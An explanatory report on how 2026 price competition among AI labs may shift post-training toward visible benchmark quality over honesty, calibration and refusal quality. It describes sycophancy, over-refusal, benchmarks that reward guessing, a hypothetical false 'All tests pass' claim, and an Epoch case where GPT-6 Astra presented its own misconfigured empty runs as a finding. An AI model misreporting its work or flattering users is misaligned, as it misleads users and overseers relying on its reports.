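# How commoditization pressure changes what AI labs post-train for

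## What post-training and commoditization are, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first pre-train the model to make these predictions using a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model answers, how it acts when it has tools such as a web browser, and what it refuses to do.

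Commoditization happens when buyers come to treat competing products as substitutes and choose on price or small visible differences. Most drivers, for example, choose a petrol station by the price on the sign. The question here is whether this kind of competition between language models changes what their developers post-train for. Developers might put more effort into visible quality, which is whatever a buyer can observe before choosing, such as a price, a rank, the style of an answer, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). They might then put less into hidden quality, which a buyer cannot easily check in advance.

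### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The main choice is the mix of examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually complete recipe from Amazon for turning a public base model into a finished assistant in eight stages. The first stage used about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Mathematics and multi-step coding made up 19% of the examples but 49% of the text the model learned to produce, because worked solutions are long. General chat made up 12% of that text.

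The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference training as the next step in the standard pipeline. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. These rankings, called preference data, are used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer decides whose preferences to collect and on which prompts.

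Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs tests on its code. In Amazon's coding stage, the reward was 1 if every selected test passed and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes the two approaches by what scores the output, which is a learned model in preference training and a program here.

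The grading model, a language model that scores answers against a written list of criteria, falls between them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes replacing conventional reward models with this method for tasks that are hard to verify, with the model being trained also acting as the grader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check.

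After choosing a judge, a developer still has to decide what to reward and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer may want to reward style, consistency or short answers as well as correctness, and each of these needs a weight. Amazon's final stage, for example, combined a reward model's score with a penalty for length. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged them into one, giving each specialist a weight that typically reflects its "relative importance". A market could influence how developers set these weights without that influence being visible in the algorithm.

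Developers also use tests to choose which version of a model to keep. Chang and colleagues tuned their reasoning stage against GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and required only that scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, not fall much. The GPQA score rose 5.3 points, while the AIME score fell by just under three, which they attributed to noise because each year's contest has only 30 problems. None of the twenty scores in their main results measures calibration or the refusal of harmful requests. At the end of development a company often has several candidates that are good at different things, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can sway the choice between them. So competition could change which model a company releases even if it had no effect on the training runs.

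### Honesty, calibration, refusal quality and sycophancy

Honesty here means that a model says what its own information supports, including about its work and its limits. Suppose a coding assistant has edited a function but had no way to run the tests. An honest report would admit this. Reporting "All tests pass" would be dishonest, but it would look better to a customer who did not check.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy are correct. A single answer, such as "Probably 1887; I'd put that at 70%," is neither well nor badly calibrated, so a buyer who wants to check calibration needs many answers and must know which are correct. That makes calibration a good example of hidden quality. It also differs from honesty, because a model can report its confidence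 faithfully and still be overconfident.

Refusal quality is how well a model declines harmful requests, answers harmless ones, and makes clear which it is doing. If someone asks how to synthesize a nerve agent, a good answer might be "I won't help make this, but I can explain how the treaty that bans it works." Refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process would be a failure. Customers notice a needless refusal at once, but a missing refusal comes to light only when someone asks for something dangerous. To prevent over-refusal, Chang and colleagues reduced the share of conversations in their instruction-following stage where the right response was to decline. This is a sensible precaution against the more visible error.

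Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the model should correct or disagree with them. In one common test, the model answers a question correctly and the user then pushes back. For example, if the model says that 91 is 7 times 13 and the user insists that 91 is prime, the sycophantic reply is "You're right, 91 is prime." Unlike most failures of honesty, sycophancy may please the user.

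### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known measure of which answers people like is Arena, a public site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

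A plain win rate would flatter a model that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for strength. A computer searches for the set of ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable. On Arena's scale, if one model's rating exceeds another's by d points, its chance of winning a vote between them is

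win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This gives 50% when d = 0, 64% for a gap of 100 points, and 91% for a gap of 400. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group that founded the site, specifies that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

Gaps at the top are far smaller than that. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. With a 24-point gap, the leader should win about 53% of votes against the seventh-placed model (1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.534). The models in places seven to ten were within two points of each other, so votes between any two of them should split almost evenly. IT之家 notes that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

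The same calculation also shows why a developer might care about small changes. If two models are evenly matched, a change that flips three or four votes in every hundred opens a gap of 24 points. A slightly warmer tone or tidier formatting could plausibly be enough, but the formula doesn't include voters' reasons, so it takes experiments to find out whether they respond to such things.

### The suspected chain of causes

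The argument that competition damages honesty needs five things to be true, one after another:

1. Models become substitutes. Buyers find several of them good enough for the job and can switch cheaply. The price cuts of 2026 are one possible sign.
2. Buyers choose on visible quality. This fails if they run thorough tests of their own, or if someone they trust publishes a measure of calibration and so makes it visible.
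3. Developers set their targets to match. They might not: a company may value honesty for its own sake, or expect a reputation for it to pay.
4. Training follows the targets, through the data, the judges, the weights between rewards or the pick of the final candidate.
5. Hidden quality suffers as a result.

These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence. Evidence that buyers chase rankings shows that an incentive exists. Only records of what a developer did can show that it acted on the incentive. Even then, the model's behaviour may not have changed, and only tests of the model can show whether it did.

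The last step is also not obvious, because visible quality can improve without anything else getting worse. Improving it could do harm in two ways. The first is conflict, where training rewards the wrong thing. If people prefer answers that agree with them and training rewards what people prefer, the model learns to be sycophantic. The second is neglect. Each new stage of training changes the same parameters as the stages before it, so it can disturb abilities that nobody was trying to change. Chang and colleagues saw this when they tried an unfiltered set of conversation prompts in their final stage and the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They had tests for both, and they filtered the data. Their published scores would not have shown a similar loss of calibration.

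Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The warning is fair, but it leaves open how much damage to expect and which of the two routes the damage takes.

### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Suppose a new model turns out to be more sycophantic or less well calibrated than the one before. Competition is only one possible reason.

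Sycophancy may be a technical side effect that would have appeared in a company with no rivals. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every major stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came in the last stage, which used checkable rewards. These results count against the simple explanation that models flatter users because developers train them on votes.

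This doesn't rule out market influence, though, because choosing fine-tuning data is also a commercial decision. The models were also small, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so some of the flattery may have come from those models.

Choices made for engineering convenience can also look like responses to market pressure. The software company JetBrains trained its Mellum2 model on checkable rewards alone. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), it did so because every prompt had a clear right answer, so the team could avoid using a noisy reward model. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores might have guessed that JetBrains was trying to climb the rankings.

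Rising capability could also explain a drop in "I don't know" answers. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, so it may give fewer "I don't know" answers and still be well calibrated. Comparing only the number of these answers across generations would therefore be misleading, and we need to compare each model's confidence with its accuracy instead.

Developers also change policy deliberately. A company may loosen its models because it thinks they refuse too much or because customers were leaving, and outsiders can't tell which. Lawsuits and regulation mostly push against loosening. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over cases that included a teenager's suicide, and a company facing such claims has strong reasons to make its models less agreeable whatever its competitors do. Embarrassment can also bring quick changes, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering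 GPT-4o update in April 2025. Pressures like these could hide a real effect of competition by cancelling it out.

Timing and differences between developers would both help to separate these explanations. Timing is easier to check. If behaviour shifts soon after a rival's launch or a price cut, and no new training method arrived in the same months, competition becomes a more likely explanation. But new methods arrive constantly, so timing alone will rarely settle the question. Differences between developers are more informative. If competition is the cause, a company that depends on public rankings should change more than one that sells through long contracts to customers who audit what they buy. But such companies also differ in size, data and taste.

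The cleanest test is to look for a trade-off within a single model. Researchers raise the reward for something visible, hold everything else fixed, and measure whether honesty, calibration or refusals get worse. This can show that the last step in the chain is possible and roughly how large the effect is. It cannot show that any company made the same change, or that competition was the reason, so it has to be read alongside evidence of what developers did.

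## How interchangeable models and their prices have become

The suspected causal chain begins with models becoming substitutes for one another. Falling prices alone are weak evidence of this, because a product can also get cheaper when it becomes more efficient to make.

Businesses that build a model into their own software usually use it through an API, an interface for sending it requests. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and the tokens a model writes cost more than the tokens it reads. A price of $4/$20 means $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

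### The price war of 2026

In early August, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) described companies cutting prices under pressure from rival models. A month later, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) put mid-tier models at 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost.

On 21 September xAI released Grok 4.7 and pitched it on performance for the price. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within hours of each other. By then, much of Grok's price advantage had gone, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

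Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July, and performs as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1. OpenAI cut its prices by 50%, but reports differ on the baseline. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, compares the new prices with a promotional price for GPT-5.6, while Mills compares them with those of earlier versions of the same models. If the promotional price is the right baseline, the cut from the ordinary price was more than half.

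DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), released V4.1 Flash the same month. The model's usage rose 172% in a week, making it the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. This shows how fast some customers can move, but OpenRouter's users chose a service built for switching, so they are probably quicker to move than most. We also can't tell how many of them dropped another model and how many found new uses for a very cheap one.

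The cuts continued into November. Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at $8/$40, down from $10/$50 for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In the price lists that IT之家 published on 30 November, four models from different companies all cost $2/$10: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments and expenses company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in "a price war that is driving down the price of AI" and making it harder for them to profit. He said they were both releasing cheaper models and cutting the price of their most expensive ones. In his view, this is how technology normally reaches the market, and optimistic investors have overlooked it.

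Kharazian's later figures support him. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in a month, while business spending on AI rose only 1.65% in October. In September, Mills had cited research by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that lower prices were increasing total spending. They were still increasing it in October, but only slightly, even though developers were processing far more text.

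### How close the rankings are

The Arena ranking for 23 to 29 November, the latest that IT之家 reported, barely differs from the previous week's. First place still had 1527 points and seventh 1503, with margins of error of 10 and 3 points respectively, so the 24-point lead is probably real but small.

The gap between the top models in the ranking widened during the price war. The top ten were within 15 points of each other in the first week of September, according to IT之家. By late November the top ten spanned 26 points, because new Google models had moved ahead.

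Some of the closeness is between models from the same company. Anthropic made all six models in places five to ten. In July it made the entire top five, which IT之家 listed within 11 points of each other. A customer choosing between two Claude models pays Anthropic either way, so comparing each company's best model is a better way to judge competition. Rival companies are still close on this measure: Google's best model scores 1527, Meta's 1512, Anthropic's 1507 and that of Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, 1488. Moonshot's best would win about 44% of votes against Google's.

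What the measure can detect is another matter. Many of the prompts behind the general ranking are probably too easy to separate strong models. Arena also runs a ranking for front-end development, where models build web pages. These are the ratings and prices of six models that appear in both:

| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens, read / written | General rating | Front-end rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
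| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 / $40 | 1502 | 1822 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 / $20 | 1507 | 1820 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $2 / $10 | 1527 | 1769 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $1.50 / $7.50 | 1512 | 1765 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $2 / $10 | 1483 | 1683 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | $2 / $6 | 1484 | 1671 |

The gaps within each column are informative, though IT之家 warns against comparing scores across rankings. The general ratings span 44 points and have little to do with price, while the front-end ratings span 151 points and the two most expensive models lead. Arena's ranking of agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) also separates the models. It measures improvement as a percentage instead of giving a rating, and Fable 5.2 scored 27% against 19% for the runner-up.

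This helps explain why large price differences have survived. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.15/$0.60, so a dollar buys about 67 times as much output from it as from Fable 5.2, but it would win only about 28% of votes against Fable 5.2 on front-end work. The higher price may be worth paying for a working website, but there is little reason to pay it for a polite email.

### Differences on real work

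Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work against criteria that Epoch would expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

In October GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place on real work, at 65%. They were also close on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports their scores as 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

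When Epoch tested newer models in November, Fable 5.2 had already set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others real Epoch tasks, but none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. A buyer could learn little from a record score about whether a model's work would be good enough to use.

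Such scores can hide errors. In the October round, for example, Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen a false result and no sign of a problem.

Epoch's tasks all come from one employer, and the leading models differ on tests that cover other kinds of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. Lee found a similar split in the previous generation, when GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering by 167 to 164. A law firm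 and a software company could have good reason to prefer different models, which counts against the idea that the best models are interchangeable.

The case that models are interchangeable is much stronger for everyday work. Kan and colleagues chose fields where the most capable models are worth most, and they note that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is not much better for most purposes than Opus 5.5, which costs half as much, and recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. The market seems to be dividing in the same way, with expensive models used for long or difficult tasks and cheaper ones for everyday work.

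Commoditization depends on how buyers treat models, and buyers can treat two models as substitutes when they aren't. If a developer makes its model much better at one kind of work but customers see only a near-tie on a general index, they will choose on price, and the improvement will earn the developer very little. So differences between the models are evidence against the claim that they are alike, but if anything they make it a more concrete worry that developers will earn little from quality buyers don't see.

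### Switching costs

At least half of the businesses in Kharazian's data that paid for AI in October paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can move work from one to the other without finding a new supplier. Of all the businesses in the data, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI product. The first two figures add up to 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both companies. Some of them may use one company's models for coding and the other's for something else, however, in which case the two are not really competing for the same job.

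Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that switching between the models themselves takes almost no effort, because routing tools remove most of the work of connecting to a new supplier. They think model developers know this and are responding by selling products built around the models, which customers will find harder to leave.

A company that has used an AI product for a year may have stored its documents, conversation history and working procedures in it, and may have signed a contract for several years or prepaid for credits. Its staff have learned how to get good results from that product. Google and Microsoft can go further by bundling AI into office software that a customer already pays for. The most ambitious version is the "digital worker," an agent that joins a team and picks up its unwritten knowledge. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched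 in June 2026, may be the first of these from a major developer. They compare it to an employee the company cannot fire.

They don't claim that all of this will work. Large customers can insist on being able to take their data elsewhere, and competition regulators can easily recognise a restrictive contract. But it is still a serious objection to the premise, because if customers can't easily switch, developers will feel less pressure to match every price cut or win every ranking.

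Lock-in wouldn't necessarily be good for honesty, because a customer who can't leave also can't easily punish a supplier whose model gets worse in ways that take months to notice. Some users also grow attached to a model's personality. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back after users protested at losing it. If a likeable personality keeps customers, developers have a commercial reason to train for one. This is an inference, since the episode shows what users wanted but not what OpenAI trained for afterwards.

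### What business buyers pay for

Ramp's figures are useful here because they record payments rather than survey answers. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). These businesses are Ramp's customers, so they may not resemble American businesses in general.

According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. Many of these top spenders are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. They can afford to test models on their own work, and their large bills give them good reason to. If they do, the buyers who matter most to developers may depend less on public rankings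 than the suspected chain implies.

Ramp found that the share of spending that went to the most capable models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) rose from 67.7% to 69.5% even as prices fell. This suggests that buyers pay for quality, but some of the increase could be a result of the price war. The group includes Opus and Sol, and in September Kharazian had told Nolan that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were among the cheaper models that businesses were moving to.

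Price may come to matter most in customer support. Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, though engineering still accounted for 72%. Kharazian expects this kind of support work to suit cheaper and faster models.

Buyers' reasons for choosing a model are harder to establish. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consulting company Caylent, told Nolan that many businesses were tightening their AI budgets and looking harder at what they got for the money. Reliability could be part of that, because somebody has to find and fix a model's mistakes. But payment records look the same whether a company pays for Opus because it makes fewer mistakes or because the company likes the way it writes, so they don't show whether reliability decides purchases. Finding out would take a survey that asked buyers to weigh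 reliability against price or, better, a record of which models they rejected and why.

Narayanan and Kapur suggest, more speculatively, that buyers may be unable to check the quality of writing and work that depends on judgement even after they receive it, so they rely on reputation and trust. A developer known for honesty would then have a reputation to protect and could charge for it.

### How price pressure could reach post-training

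A developer can cut prices without changing post-training. OpenAI credited its September price cuts to better caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, and to more efficient inference, which means running the finished model. If that is the whole explanation, there is no reason to expect the models to behave differently. But some other ways of making a model cheaper do involve training.

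A developer can use a large model to teach a small one, a method called distillation. The large model answers many prompts, and the small model learns to reproduce the answers or to match the probability that the large model gave to each possible next token. This practice is well documented. For example, the open models that Yang and colleagues tested for sycophancy had learned partly from the output of larger commercial models. OpenAI may have made Sol and Luna this way, which would fit Nolan's description of them as offshoots of GPT-6 Astra for everyday work. This is an inference, though, because a developer can also make a smaller relative of a model by other means.

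The effect on calibration is also inferred, and only tests can show how the cheapest models actually behave. If the large model states the date of an obscure treaty confidently because it has learned the date, the small model may pick up the confident tone along with the answer, and then use the same tone for treaties it has learned nothing about. But the small model's calibration could also improve if the large model expresses doubt at the right moments and the small model copies it.

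Shorter reasoning is another way to save money. Many models write out their working before they answer, and customers pay for every token of it. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model, and that each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). A week later OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The two models have the same list price, so if the claim is right, most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens.

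Sources document that longer outputs cost more and that developers sometimes train for brevity. Amazon's recipe, for example, included a penalty for long answers. The claim that the price war led any of the large companies to shorten their models' reasoning is an inference, and so is the claim that this would do harm. A model will be cheaper to run if it stops repeating itself or stops rereading its own calculations, but only the second change will make it miss more of its mistakes.

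Finally, a company with shrinking margins could spend less on checking its models for honesty, calibration and refusal quality, and customers would rarely notice. This is the least documented possibility, and the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 went through the company's most rigorous testing so far for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and outside groups also evaluated it. Anthropic also gave it the same tier of safeguards as Fable 5.1, a more advanced model. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include a testing budget.

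Labs may be shorter of time than of money. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 sixty days after Opus 5, and OpenAI released Sol and Luna in the same month as the model they came from. Such short schedules leave little time for slow tests, such as following users for several weeks to see whether a model has begun to flatter them, though we can't tell from the dates alone whether either company skipped any.

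## What economic theory predicts

Two classic economics papers address parts of the worry that sellers neglect what buyers cannot see. One explains why people put less effort into work that nobody measures, and the other describes what can happen to a market when buyers can't judge what they are buying. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and it isn't obvious that the market for AI meets them.

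### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test instead. Both can be right, because a bonus changes what people work on as well as how hard they work.

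Suppose the test measures basic skills perfectly and higher-order thinking not at all. The best bonus rate for basic skills is then

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The school should pay a smaller bonus than basic skills alone would justify if the two tasks compete for the same hours (C₁₂ is positive), and a larger one if they help each other (C₁₂ is negative).

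Improving a language model's visible quality could help or hurt its hidden quality. A model that reasons better may score higher on benchmarks and also catch more of its own mistakes. But researchers' hours and training runs are limited, so working on a coding benchmark leaves less of both for calibration.

In the paper's starkest result, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some effort on courtesy and detail, and the builder finds an hour of that effort exactly as tiring as an hour spent on speed. Then any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee. The flat fee works only because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided, so some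 of that work can go into courtesy and detail.

Nobody can offer an AI developer a flat fee in this sense. The homeowner writes the builder's contract, but the reward for topping a benchmark comes from many separate customers, none of whom can choose to weaken it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar difference in fast food, where a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive. They argue that strong incentives suit the franchisee because the franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and loses money by neglecting it. An AI developer similarly owns its reputation, but how far this restrains it depends on whether customers ever discover what it neglects.

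Their other remedy is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could do this by setting up an honesty team whose success doesn't depend on benchmark scores. But both teams would be training the same parameters, and somebody would still have to choose which candidate model to release.

### When buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) studies markets rather than employers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged it probably the most important work in the economics of information.

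In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them. The cars left on sale have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them too. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth at most three-quarters of it to a buyer on average, so nobody buys anything.

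The market for language models hasn't collapsed as Akerlof's used-car market does. Buyers can see much of a model's quality, and most use it repeatedly. Developers also choose how good to make their models, while Akerlof's car owners choose only whether to sell. But a narrower version of his argument still applies. If buyers can't tell two developers apart on calibration, they will pay both the same for it, and the one that spent more will earn no return on the extra spending.

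Akerlof adds that the returns to quality then go mainly to sellers as a group. This applies to AI too. If people judge the honesty of all AI by whichever chatbot they used last, a developer that improves its calibration also improves its rivals' reputations, and one that neglects calibration shares the reputational damage with them.

"The Market for Lemons" also lists institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from it again. This works well for hotels, because guests know after one night whether the bed was bad. It works less well for AI models, because a user who gets a confident but wrong date for a treaty may never find out. An independent tester that published calibration results would be closer to a licensing body, since customers wouldn't have to find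 the errors themselves.

The "full disclosure principle", which lecture notes from MIT treat as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result, predicts that sellers will reveal their quality if they can prove it cheaply. The best seller does so because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. Buyers then think less of the sellers who have stayed silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. The principle would apply to calibration only if there were a test that developers couldn't game and buyers noticed when a developer left out the result.

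### An illustration with two kinds of quality

A small calculation, original to this report, shows how these ideas fit together. Its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

A lab has 100 units of effort to divide between visible quality, v, and hidden quality, h. It chooses the division that maximises

L√v + (L·s + m)√h

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. L is how readily buyers switch to whichever lab looks better, and s is how well they detect hidden quality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as well as visible quality). The number m is how much the lab itself cares about hidden quality, regardless of what buyers notice.

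At the best division, the lab can't gain by moving a little effort from one side to the other, so L/√v must equal (L·s + m)/√h. Rearranging gives

h/v = (s + m/L)²

With m = 0.7, the lab's effort on hidden quality comes out as follows:

| How readily buyers switch (L) | h when buyers detect little (s = 0.3) | h when buyers detect everything (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 74 |
| 2 | 30 | 65 |
| 7 | 14 | 55 |
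| Without limit | 8 | 50 |

Competition reduces h in both columns, but h never falls below 50 when buyers detect everything. The lab's own concern enters the formula as m/L, which shrinks towards zero as buyers switch more readily. The term s, which reflects what buyers can detect, doesn't shrink, so competition removes only what the lab gives unprompted.

When s = 0.3, a lab with no concern of its own for hidden quality (m = 0) would put about 8 units into it at every level of competition. Competition lowers hidden quality only at labs that care about it. To keep h at 50 as L rises from 1 to 7, either the lab would have to care seven times as much, or buyers would have to get better at detection, with s rising from 0.3 to 0.9.

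The calculation leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make it too pessimistic. Buyers who miss a fault today may discover it in six months, so a lab that wants to keep them as customers will act as though s were already higher. Courts can also make a lab pay for harm that buyers didn't foresee, which gives the lab a reason to put more weight on h.

The lab's budget also need not stay at 100 units. At L = 7 the lab gives hidden quality about 14% of its effort, so a budget of 363 units would bring the effort on hidden quality back to 50. Competition could enlarge the budget that much if it attracted enough customers or investment, but a price war that cut margins would make this harder.

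The calculation is too optimistic because it accounts for neglect but not direct conflict. For example, a benchmark that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess rewards guessing.

### When rivals' biases cancel out

The illustration follows a single lab, but several papers from 2026 study how rival AI providers respond to one another. In one of them, competition greatly benefits users.

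*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to choose treatments. Each AI provider has ties to a drug company and wants the doctor to prescribe that company's drug, though it also wants patients to get good treatment. No provider's aims match the doctor's, but their biases cancel out when averaged across providers, because each company gains sales at the others' expense.

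More generally, the theorem requires that some weighted average of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, match the user's interests to within an error ε for every action and every state of the world. Each provider commits to a way of answering, which corresponds to releasing a model with fixed parameters. The user evaluates all of them and chooses the one that serves her best on average. In any equilibrium, meaning a situation where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider. If interests run on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

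The proof uses the fact that any provider could win the user over by releasing a perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one the aligned model would bring. The present outcome must therefore also serve any weighted average of their interests at least as well. One such average matches the user's own interests to within ε, so she can't be much worse off in the present outcome than with the aligned model. The error ε enters once for each of the two outcomes, so she loses at most 2ε.

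A variety of providers doesn't guarantee full information if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer who wants acquittals. The judge's interests equal the sum of the lawyers' interests, and the accused is guilty with probability two-thirds. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half of the guilty as innocent. The judge's payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

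Collina and colleagues tested how realistic the condition about averages is by rewording a single prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly different AI judges, which then scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single judge. On film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A simple average worked badly, and for films it was worse than the best single judge. These tests show that different errors can cancel out, but this is easier with reworded prompts than with models from real developers, who use similar data and methods and all want customers to come back.

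Averaging across providers would not cancel a bias they all share. Suppose, for illustration, that each provider wants what the user wants plus a bonus of up to 0.4 for answers that please her. Every weighted average then contains the same bonus. The best available ε is 0.2, and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.4, as large as the whole bias. Adding more providers with the same bias wouldn't improve the guarantee. Sycophancy could well be such a bias, because all providers benefit commercially from pleasing users.

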